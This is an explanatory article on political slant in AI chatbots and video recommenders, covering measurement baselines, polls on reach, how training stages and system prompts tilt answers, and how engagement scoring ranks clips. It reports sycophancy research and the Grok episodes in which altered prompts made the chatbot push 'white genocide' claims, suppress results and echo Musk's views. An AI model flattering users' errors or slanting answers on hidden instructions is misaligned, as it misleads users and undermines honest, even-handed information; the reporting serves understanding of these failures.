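# Political slant and propaganda in AI chatbots and in recommended video

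## What political slant means for a chatbot and for a video feed

Political slant is a systematic tilt towards one political side, relative to a stated baseline. An AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude is slanted if its answers about candidates, policies and the news lean one way overall, and a video platform such as TikTok or YouTube is slanted if the political clips it recommends do. A single lopsided answer or partisan clip is weak evidence of slant.

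A chatbot is a product in which a large language model, a system trained to predict text, writes answers to users in conversation. A video platform uses a recommender, an algorithm that selects and orders other people's videos for each user. Most research on either comes from the United States, where a "side" normally means the Democrats or the Republicans. A single left–right scale captures less of the political differences in a country with six parties in parliament.

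### One question to a chatbot

Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours one September evening going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). He told the chatbot that he usually votes Republican but chooses a Democrat or a third party when the Republican belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. When he reached the Senate race, he brought up immigration, where he considers himself on the left.

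The reply described Republican senator Shelley Moore Capito's record of supporting stronger border enforcement, funding for the immigration agencies and the Trump administration's border policies. It included almost nothing about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson. According to the reply, Anderson had published less detail on immigration, and the chatbot had avoided filling the gap with generic Democratic positions.

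Johnson got one written answer, and the chatbot had already selected what to include. It gave one candidate a list and the other a sentence. That difference might be a slant towards one candidate, or it might fairly reflect what the two had put on the record.

Several stages produce an answer like this one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Preference tuning then makes it more likely to give the kind of answer that raters, or a model imitating them, score highly. Before the user's first message, the company gives the chatbot standing instructions, called a system prompt. If the user has left memory on, the product adds material from earlier conversations. It may also search the web and pass what it finds to the model. Finally, the model writes the answer a fragment at a time, with enough randomness that the same question seldom produces the same text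 twice.

### An evening with a video feed

A video feed can show users political content they never asked for. *How TikTok Shapes Young People’s Politics* (Wong, 2026) describes how this might happen in an evening. A user opens TikTok to watch a funny reaction video. Three swipes later, someone is explaining a raid by ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. In the next video, a creator reacts to an outbreak of cyclosporiasis, a gut infection, and after that someone talks about disability justice or immigration detention. Then the user sees recipes and travel tips again.

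This user's input was how long they watched each clip and which ones they liked, shared or swiped away. They typed no question and may not have wanted politics at all.

On a video platform, creators upload videos, and the platform's moderators and filters remove some of them or limit their reach. The recommender then picks a shortlist for each user from what remains and ranks it, largely by predicted engagement, meaning watch time, likes, comments and shares. The app plays the top of the list and records the user's reactions, which shape the next shortlist.

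A chatbot's slant can show in a single text, through what it puts first or leaves out, but a researcher has to examine the sequence of videos to find a feed's slant. Ten fiercely partisan clips can make a balanced feed if five favor each side, while ten mild ones can all lean the same way. Different parties may also be responsible for a feed's slant. A feed may tilt to the right because of the algorithm, the user's own habits, or simply because more right-wing creators were uploading that week.

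### Slant, propaganda and persuasion

Slant is a property of an output and requires neither intent nor open endorsement. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races put political questions through their own accounts in the last days before the 2026 midterms. Two AI models then judged the answers. In the preliminary results, the models found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. They still found partisan differences, which seemed to come from what the answers emphasized.

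Propaganda is a message that a government or other organised actor makes, or arranges for others to make, to move public opinion its way. It can be accurate, and it can carry its maker's name. Persuasion happens when a message changes what a person believes, feels or intends to do.

Slant, propaganda and persuasion are worth distinguishing because each can occur without the others. A chatbot may lean left because of how people scored its answers during training, without anyone intending to spread propaganda. A government ministry may flood TikTok with clips that persuade nobody. A fair summary of two candidates may change a voter's mind for good reasons.

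### Tilted compared with what?

Calling an output slanted implies that it departs from a neutral position. People who argue about slant often disagree more about which position is neutral than about the output.

The simplest baseline is equal treatment, which means giving both sides the same amount of space, an equally kind tone and the same number of clips. The Algorithms+Elections Project used something close to this. Its judges rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with zero in the middle. Equal treatment is fairly easy to check, but it is a poor test when one side has the facts wrong. If one party's claim about last year's inflation is false, an accurate answer will please the other party more, and it would be odd to call the answer slanted for that reason.

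The facts are therefore an appealing baseline, but they can't settle many political questions, such as how many refugees a country should admit.

Where the facts do not supply a baseline, public opinion can. By that standard, a chatbot is neutral if its positions match those of the average voter. But public opinion changes over time and differs between countries, and a majority can be mistaken. Expert opinion is steadier on technical matters such as vaccines or trade, but experts have political views too, and a chatbot that follows them closely will look biased to anyone who distrusts them.

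Video feeds add two more possible baselines. Researchers can compare a feed with the stock of uploaded videos, meaning what a user would see if the platform drew political clips at random. Or they can compare it with what the user would have chosen unaided. The second comparison directly addresses the complaint that algorithms push people toward videos they would not have chosen themselves, but it is very hard to make because the recommender has already influenced the habits of almost everyone who uses the platform.

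The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that 70 of every 100 election videos on a platform favour Republicans, and that a user's feed contains 60 pro-Republican clips and 40 pro-Democratic ones. The feed leans Republican by ten percentage points compared with an even split, but Democratic by ten points compared with the election videos on the platform. Both statements are true, so a headline that reports either one without its baseline is close to useless.

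### Reading the size of an effect

Studies of persuasion use different attitude scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If support for a policy is measured from 0 to 100 and the answers have an SD of 25 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is a shift of 2.5 points. If the answers also follow a bell curve, that shift would move a person from the exact middle to above about 54 percent of the people who never received the message. A large study can detect a shift of this size, but it would be too small to notice in a friend.

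Because the SD depends on how much people's answers vary, the same 2.5-point move counts as 0.25 SD on a question where people mostly agree and the SD is only 10.

Researchers can also express the slant of answers in standard deviations (SD). The Algorithms+Elections Project compared ChatGPT's answers with memory on and off. Answers with memory differed in slant from answers without it by 0.12 SD more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. A single answer can change much more than the average. One Republican participant asked whom to vote for in Ohio's Senate race, naming prescription drug costs as the main concern. The answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on, so memory moved it towards the user's party and, in this case, also towards even-handedness.

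Other studies measure the share of people who support a candidate. If support goes from 48 to 51 percent, it has risen by three percentage points. The same change can be reported as a rise of about 6 percent, which sounds larger. A three-point rise on a 0-to-100 rating scale is different, because the average rating can rise when everyone likes the candidate slightly more, even if no one changes their vote.

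How researchers deliver the message matters as much as the unit. In a survey experiment, they randomly assign some participants to read an argument, watch a clip or talk with a chatbot as part of a questionnaire, while others get something neutral. Both groups then give their opinions. Nearly everyone in the first group receives the message, so the experiment measures its effect once it has a person's attention. It cannot measure how often that person would have come across the message at home, or whether they would have stayed to the end. A field experiment is also randomized, but it takes place during people's everyday use of a product, perhaps over several weeks. A political clip then has to compete for attention with everything else on the phone and whatever else the person is doing. This setting is closer to life, but the results are usually noisier.

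Many participants in field experiments also don't do what researchers ask, so these studies often report an intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not the person received it. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 randomly chosen people to follow some political channels for a month, and half of them comply. Afterwards, 52 percent of the full 1,000 support a policy, against 50 percent of a comparison group, so the intent-to-treat effect is two percentage points. If the request changed nothing for those who ignored it, and nobody in the comparison group followed the channels, then following them raised support by about four points among those who did. The two-point figure is a better estimate of how the same request would affect a population, while the four-point figure is a better estimate of how the videos affect people who watch them.

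### How many people get politics this way

Reach therefore matters as well as persuasiveness, and the reach of chatbots is hard to measure. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,273 US adults in mid-October 2026 and found that 8 percent were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The Algorithms+Elections Project compares this with a figure of 40 percent from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, two American civic organisations, and attributes the difference to how pollsters ask the question.

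Other polls support this. Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports on a Gallup question about how much people rely on AI for news. In *Americans and AI 2026*, also for Pew, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked whether people ever get news from chatbots. According to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, the polling firm Change Research asked registered voters which sources they were likely to use. Verasight asked the most loosely worded question of the four, in *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about whether people use AI to inform themselves on politics at all.

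| Source | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor (Gallup, May 2026) | Adults who rely on AI "a great deal" or "a fair amount" for news and information | 7% |
| Van Green (October 2026) | Adults using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Gottfried and colleagues (February 2026) | Adults who ever get news from chatbots | 13% |
| caucusai (Change Research, May 2026) | Registered voters likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates | 15% |
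| Algorithms+Elections Project (citing the two civic organisations) | Adults who have used AI for election-related information | 40% |
| Verasight (April 2026) | Adults who ever use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | about 44% |

Asking whether people have ever used a chatbot for political information counts many occasional users. In September 2025, Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* found that 14 percent of adults used them this way several times a week and another 14 percent less than once a month. Asking only about chatbots probably misses some people, too. Six in ten adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Someone who looks up a candidate and reads the summary has gotten political information from a language model, but may well tell a pollster that they never use chatbots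 for politics.

In 2025, only 9 percent of US adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that the share who get news this way has since risen slightly. Even with a small audience, chatbots may matter in races where voters have little other information. Several voters told NPR that they turn to chatbots for down-ballot races, which news outlets cover thinly.

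Video has a larger regular audience than chatbots. One in five US adults regularly get news on TikTok, and among those under 30 the share is 39 percent, up from 9 percent in 2020 (Matsa, 2026, *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok*). In an earlier Pew survey, YouTube was close behind in that age group, at 41 percent to TikTok's 43 (communicateonline.me, *TikTok becomes leading social news platform for American young adults, Pew says*).

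These numbers are not directly comparable with the chatbot figures, because "regularly get news" and "use for election information" are different questions. Social media is also not most adults' main source on voting and election processes. In March 2026, 14 percent named it as their main source and 37 percent named the news media, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ main sources of information on various topics are diverse*.

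All of these surveys rely on what people remember and how they label it. This is a particular weakness for feeds, where someone may see a clip about an immigration raid between two recipe videos and not think of it as "getting news".

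## How training and product choices tilt a chatbot's answers

Any stage in producing a chatbot's answer can tilt it. Researchers can sometimes measure one stage's effect by comparing a model before and after that stage. They mostly have to use small open models, because companies rarely release the training data or intermediate versions of their commercial models.

### The text a model starts from

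A model is more likely to express an opinion that is common in its pretraining text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used two other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5 percent of the pretraining documents took a political side. Among those, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, depending on the dataset. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifying models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones.

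The team then had the models agree or disagree with 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. OLMo 3 leaned the same way right after pretraining as it did at the end of training. Across eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare, the stances in the data and in the answers had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only eight policy areas and the pretraining datasets are so similar (their stances correlate at 0.96) that a model's answers would probably also match text it wasn't trained on. Establishing that the text causes the lean would require changing the text and retraining the model, which is expensive and which Ceron and colleagues did not do.

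*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with finished chat models. One test counted phrases typical of Democrats in Congress ("gun violence", "minimum wage") and of Republicans ("southern border", "balanced budget"). Base models wrote a little more like Democrats than Republicans, and chat models leaned much further the same way. Part of the difference may arise because base models often ramble, which makes any lean harder to detect. Democratic phrases may also be more common in everyday English.

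Values a model picks up in pretraining can survive later training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models, which stand in for human raters during preference tuning and are usually built on top of an existing language model. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom", and one built on Google's Gemma to variants of "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. Christian and colleagues trained more pairs of reward models on identical data, and the difference persisted. Love and freedom aren't party positions, but a company evidently can't assume that the same raters will produce the same values in any model.

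### Fine-tuning on written examples

A base model continues text and often ignores instructions. To make it answer questions, developers fine-tune it on examples of requests paired with good replies. These examples may do more to set a model's political stances than anything else after pretraining.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of Llama and Qwen models throughout fine-tuning and asked each copy 550 questions that call for a value judgement, such as whether a country should stop immigration. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of the training. Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, made the same starting model only slightly more neutral but raised its probability of supporting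 immigration by 15 points. Neither dataset was made for a political purpose, and WildChat probably made the model neutral because the older ChatGPT model in those conversations tended to dodge such questions.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the politics of the training data directly. They took 200 American survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, and trained three open models on eleven mixtures of those answers, from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. On questions covered in training, the models' answers were more one-sided than the mixture. On other questions, answers moved in the same direction but less far. When the models reasoned before answering, as many current chatbots do on harder questions, their answers still followed the mixture, but the exaggeration mostly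 disappeared.

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove a political lean from models that already had one. With one Llama model, a second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of answers from both sides worked whatever the model's initial lean. Preference tuning on an even mix barely changed the lean, and a strongly partisan model returned to the middle only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other side. A company that finds a lean in its chatbot therefore can't count on a balanced set of ratings to fix it.

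One-sided training can also make a model worse at presenting the other side on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one end of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question. With more training, they also began to fail when told to answer from the opposite side, mainly because they could no longer recognise which answer matched it. Extra practice at recognising the two views restored much of their ability to answer from the opposite side, but their default lean mostly remained. The training was far more one-sided than a company's would be, but the fine-tuning effects also appeared on a small set of political survey questions. If a commercial model had the same problem, a user who asked for the best conservative case would get a poor one and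 might think the conservative position itself was weak.

### What raters reward

In preference tuning, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard mathematics. It begins with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden reward *r* and that the gap between two rewards determines how often raters choose each answer:

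P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

Equal rewards give 50 percent, and adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices. They then adjust the chatbot's model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. A number called beta (β) sets the weight of the penalty. The ideal solution is:

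tuned probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100 percent. A small β means a weak penalty and a large change. Some papers, including one by Dierking and colleagues, use β for the inverse, so a large β in them means a large change.

The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks about raising the minimum wage, and the model is at first equally likely to open with the gain for low-paid workers (phrasing A) or the cost to small employers (phrasing B). Raters prefer A 55 percent of the time. The reward gap is the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.2. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 0.2/0.1 = 2, and exp(2) is about 7.4. The model becomes about 7.4 times as likely to write A as B, so it writes A about 88 percent of the time and B about 12 percent.

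| Share of raters who prefer A | A after tuning, β = 1 | A after tuning, β = 0.5 | A after tuning, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split, and at lower values it exaggerates it. The pretraining text also affects the result. If the model had originally written A only 20 percent of the time, tuning at β = 0.1 would have raised that to about 65 percent.

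The raters in this example may have preferred A because they found it warmer or easier to read, not because they were partisans. They also may not resemble the electorate, and a pool that leans slightly to one side is enough to produce a strong default.

Real training only approximates the formula, and the amount of exaggeration depends on the method. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, exaggeration was strong when training ended with direct preference optimization, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. It was weakest when training ended with a method that scores several of the model's own answers against each other.

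The effect of preference tuning also depends on how much the preferred and rejected answers differ politically. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two usually take much the same stance in standard preference datasets. They concluded that preference tuning rarely changes the stances a model learned in fine-tuning, but the effect varied by method. With one popular dataset, three tuning methods raised support for immigration by 2, 11 and 18 percentage points.

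Reward models do have a political slant, however. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested several of them on 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

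The researchers then removed subjective preferences from the process by training new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones. They used four datasets of science questions, encyclopedia facts, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge, and removed the little political content they found (about 2 percent of one dataset and under 1 percent of the others). The models still favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases, and larger models usually did so more strongly. The lean was clearest on climate, energy and labour unions, and it reversed on taxes. Fulay and colleagues found that simple word patterns, such as more negations in false statements, couldn't explain the result on three of the four datasets, and the cause is still unknown.

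Commercial models may receive more of this tuning than open ones. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) report that closed models scored as more culturally progressive than open ones in their audit. They suggest that extra tuning is the reason, but they did not test this.

### Agreeing with the user

Tuning a model on raters' preferences can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to fit answers to the user's apparent beliefs or wishes. If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the person asking, those answers receive a higher reward, and tuning makes them more common.

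Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The team then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the final reply more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and more accurate on the rest.

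So most of the rewards favoured correction, and preference tuning does not have to make a model sycophantic. The size of the effect also depends on how consistent the model's answers were. If a model almost always gives the correct reply, it produces few replies that agree with a user's mistake, so tuning has few of them to promote. This is a reason to expect more sycophancy on contested political questions, where a model could plausibly answer either way, though these tests used questions with known answers.

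Some raters may reward a mistake because they find the agreeable reply kinder, and others because they share the user's error. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the reply, as happens when users click a thumbs-up, but they haven't tested this.

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, makes political slant harder to measure. Training that rewards agreement can teach a chatbot to favour restrictive immigration policies when the user opposes immigration and permissive ones when the user supports it. Hiring equal numbers of Democratic and Republican raters would not remove this tendency, because both groups may prefer answers that agree with them. An audit that uses only neutral questions could show no slant even if many users get answers that lean their own way.

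Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops tuning from making a model more sycophantic. But training with it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when users reveal their views only through the wording of a question.

### The rules companies write

AI companies also write down how their chatbots should treat politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens by stating that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction". The company's rulebook, the Model Spec, sets objectivity as the default and leaves the user in control. OpenAI breaks bias into five behaviours: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side where several are legitimate,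 and refusing to engage without a valid reason.

Such rules can affect a model because the company turns them into examples and scores. OpenAI wrote reference answers that follow its standard and had another model grade replies against that standard, aiming to both test and train its chatbots. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower on bias than earlier ones, though the drop may not be due to the rules, since the newer models also differ in many other ways. They still showed bias when questions were emotionally charged, and more so when those questions were liberal than when they were conservative.

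Other companies use different words for the goal. Anthropic aims for "even-handedness", according to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, and Elon Musk's company xAI promises political neutrality for its chatbot, Grok. Neutrality might mean taking no position, while balance means presenting each side well. Both can conflict with a third standard, expert consensus. OpenAI's rule on one-sided coverage applies only where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints", so someone has to decide whether doubts about vaccines, for example, qualify.

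Free Systems gives an example of neutrality carried too far. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini who had harmed society more, Elon Musk by tweeting memes or Hitler, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Google soon fixed that answer, but a general rule is harder to write. A chatbot has to distinguish questions that the evidence settles from questions that depend on values, and people often disagree about which are which.

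On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets requirements for the language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful on factual matters, acknowledge uncertainty and be nonpartisan. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write these principles into contracts and request documentation from vendors.

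The order does not cover chatbots people use at home, but a company that sells to the government may prefer to train one model for everybody. The order's own neutrality is also disputable, since its leading example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause of the left. Free Systems objected that the administration demanded freedom from ideological bias without explaining how to define it, measure it, or keep the demand from turning into censorship.

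### Grok and the system prompt

Training takes weeks or months, while a company can rewrite the system prompt in minutes. Grok showed how much that can do.

On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on the social network X kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa for several hours. When a baseball podcast asked about the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson, the account gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). SpaceDaily reports that when a user asked about the repeated references, the reply attributed them to instructions from "my creators at xAI".

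A chatbot's account of its own instructions is poor evidence, but xAI's explanation largely agreed with Grok's. The company said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the change bypassed xAI's review process and that the company reversed it. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had himself accused the country's leaders of pushing for a genocide of white people.

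The episode is unusually clear evidence of where a slant came from. Nobody retrains a large model in a few hours, so neither the pretraining text nor the raters can have made the subject suddenly appear in replies about baseball.

In February, Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that another prompt change had made Grok suppress results containing claims that Musk and Trump spread misinformation. xAI again called the change unapproved.

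In July, xAI deliberately changed Grok's prompt, instructing it to treat the media's subjective viewpoints as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views it could substantiate, according to Fortune (2025). The New York Times had been asking Grok the same 41 political questions over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). A few sentences in a prompt can evidently change many answers, but not all in the intended direction. The Times's comparison isolates the prompt's effect less clearly than the May episode does, because xAI was updating its product during those months and other changes may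 have contributed.

Outsiders can check a system prompt only if the company publishes it. After the May episode, xAI promised to publish its prompts. In July 2025, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind disclosed the prompts of its leading systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Publication doesn't guarantee that outsiders can see every instruction. That month, xAI blamed a burst of antisemitic replies partly on a line telling Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison looked for the line in the history of xAI's published prompts and didn't find it.

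### Search and memory

A chatbot that searches the web can also pick up a slant from the pages it finds. In an extreme case in July 2025, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought about a controversial subject, because it inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk (The Decoder, 2025). xAI then added an instruction to answer from "independent analysis".

Ordinary searches can tilt an answer without any such inference. The lopsided reply that Adam Johnson got about West Virginia's Senate race could have come from an accurate summary of what was online about each candidate. A search that returns mostly national newspapers will also support different answers from one that returns mostly campaign websites or posts on X.

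Researchers could isolate the effect of web search by giving the same model the same question with search on and off, or with different sets of pages. OpenAI left web search out of its bias evaluation because separate systems find and select the sources. Its low bias scores are therefore weak evidence of how the model handles questions that depend on current news, including many about candidates.

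Memory lets the model also adapt to what the user has revealed before. Shapira and colleagues point out that a user's stance can build up over several turns of a conversation, and a stored note that someone votes Republican could plausibly work the same way. The Algorithms+Elections Project tested the effect of memory directly by switching it on and off in ChatGPT for the same person and question.

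### Raters, sources or facts?

Most chatbots that researchers have tested lean left by American standards, and people disagree about why. Some blame the companies' training choices. Rozado found that chat models lean further left than base models, and that cheap fine-tuning on partisan text can turn a model into a "LeftwingGPT" or a "RightwingGPT". On this view, the lean results from product decisions that companies could change, even if they didn't consciously choose it. The training data of OLMo 3 partly supports this view. Ceron and colleagues counted more than six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in its fine-tuning examples and about four and a half in its preference data, both well above the ratios in pretraining text.

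A second explanation is that models reflect the text they are trained on. The internet text in the open datasets leans left, and OLMo 3 already leaned left before it was trained on human ratings or human-written examples. But Santurkar and colleagues (2023), cited by Fulay and colleagues, found that base models started further to the right and moved left with fine-tuning.

The third explanation is that left-leaning claims are more often true on some questions. If right-leaning statements about the climate are more often false, a model trained to score true statements higher should give right-leaning ones lower scores, and calling that bias would penalise the model for being accurate. The truthfulness experiment is the best evidence for this explanation because its training data contained no opinions from raters and almost no politics.

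The same experiment also shows the limits of the argument. The models leaned left on labour unions and right on taxes, and it's hard to see how basic science questions could settle either. Many of the statements they scored were about what a government ought to do, which no fact can make true. The language model GPT-3.5 wrote all the statements and may have worded one side's more convincingly. The reward models may also have learned from pretraining that factual-sounding prose and left-leaning opinions tend to appear together, in which case the slant would again come from the sources.

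The evidence best fits a combination of causes. Open pretraining text gives models a mild lean, and later training often strengthens it. Facts can explain some of the lean on topics like climate change, but they can't explain a preference about how many immigrants to admit. Outsiders can't inspect the training data for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so they don't know whether the same mix of causes applies to those models.

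People who agree on why chatbots lean politically can disagree about the remedy. Rozado wants chatbots to be accurate on facts and neutral on any lawful opinion, and warns that if they all lean one way, society will hear fewer views and half the public may stop trusting chatbots. Chatbots with varied politics would carry a different risk, since users could choose the one that flatters their views. Ceron and colleagues reject equal amounts of left and right text in training data as a goal, because some opinions, such as defenses of Nazism, don't deserve equal space. They would rather companies disclose what is in the data so others can trace a lean to its source.

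## How a video recommender decides which political clips people see

YouTube's engineers have published papers on how their recommender chooses videos. TikTok has described its recommender only in broad terms, and much of what outsiders know about how it scores videos comes from an internal document leaked in 2021.

### From billions of videos to a short list

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual stages of a large video recommender. The system first gathers a short list of candidates from the whole library. A model then predicts how the user would react to each candidate, including whether they would click and how long they would watch. The system combines those predictions into one score per video and sorts the list by score. Last, it adjusts the order for other goals such as variety, so that near-identical clips don't fill the page.

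YouTube selects a short list from billions of videos and scores only those, so a clip left off the list cannot appear. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how YouTube now does part of this selection with an adapted language model, for both long videos and Shorts. Each video has a code, computed from its content and from which other videos people watch along with it. The model uses a user's viewing history, including channel names and how much of each video the user watched, to predict the codes of videos the user is likely to click next.

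The recommender can do this without a label such as "Republican". If people who watch one senator's clips also tend to watch a certain podcaster, the two will probably have similar codes, and the podcaster will be among the candidates for the senator's viewers.

### Turning predictions into a score

The simplest way to rank the short list is to multiply each predicted reaction by a weight and add up the results:

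score = Σ (predicted probability of a reaction × weight of that reaction)

For watch time, the predicted number of seconds replaces the probability. Wu and colleagues give a weighted sum as an example of the formulas behind most existing systems, and say that Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video company Kuaishou are among the companies that use such formulas. According to Gizmodo, TikTok's leaked document contained a similar equation, with terms for likes, comments, playing time and whether the user plays the video at all. The document described the equation as "highly simplified", and TikTok may have changed the system a great deal since 2021.

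A company sets the weights to suit its goals. The leaked TikTok document listed four goals, according to Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind*: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. *What Makes TikTok Tick* reports that TikTok confirmed the document was authentic, and that the company's main aim was to add daily users by getting people to stay longer and come back more often. According to FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021), the computer scientist Julian McAuley, who reviewed the document, called the method "traditional stuff" and credited TikTok's success to its huge amounts of data and highly engaged users.

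In an example with invented numbers, a platform gives clips 1 point per second watched, 20 per like and 100 per comment. It has two clips about an immigration bill, one calmly explaining it and the other attacking the politicians who wrote it.

| Predicted reaction | Calm explainer | Attack clip |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time (1 point per second) | 12 seconds = 12 points | 14 seconds = 14 points |
| Like (20 points) | 4% chance = 0.8 points | 5% chance = 1 point |
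| Comment (100 points) | 0.5% chance = 0.5 points | 2% chance = 2 points |
| Score | 13.3 | 17 |

The attack clip scores higher, although nothing in the formula measures politics or hostility, and an angry comment counts as much as a grateful one. Dropping comments from the formula wouldn't change the order, because the attack clip also holds attention for longer. But suppose the company also subtracts 200 points multiplied by the predicted chance that a viewer taps "Not Interested", which is 0.5 percent for the explainer and 3 percent for the attack clip. The explainer then scores 12.3 and the attack clip 11. A choice of weights that looks purely technical can therefore change which clip people see.

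YouTube has moved away from a hand-built formula. In 2019 its system still scored videos on the engagement it expected right away, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), which tested a version that aimed at engagement over many days. The system that Wu and colleagues describe goes further and tries to maximise long-term satisfaction. With a single goal, it ranks each video by this quantity:

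score = [chance of a click / (chance of a click + chance of leaving)] × lift

"Leaving" means abandoning the page at that video. The lift is the extra satisfaction YouTube expects, now and later, if the user clicks on the video instead of leaving. A video with a 30 percent chance of a click, a 10 percent chance of leaving and a lift of 4 scores 3. A video with a 20 percent chance of a click, the same chance of leaving and a lift of 6 scores 4, so it ranks higher.

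This should work against clickbait that people regret watching. It's less clear that it works against partisan video, since a viewer may be very satisfied with a video that insults the other party.

### Safety rules and feedback

Platforms also add rules that override the score. TikTok, for example, has measures to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. It withheld them from about 10 percent of its users as a comparison group, according to *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026), which draws on a confidential company document obtained by Bloomberg. That group included a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The case did not involve politics, but it shows that two users of the same app may have feeds built under different rules on the same day.

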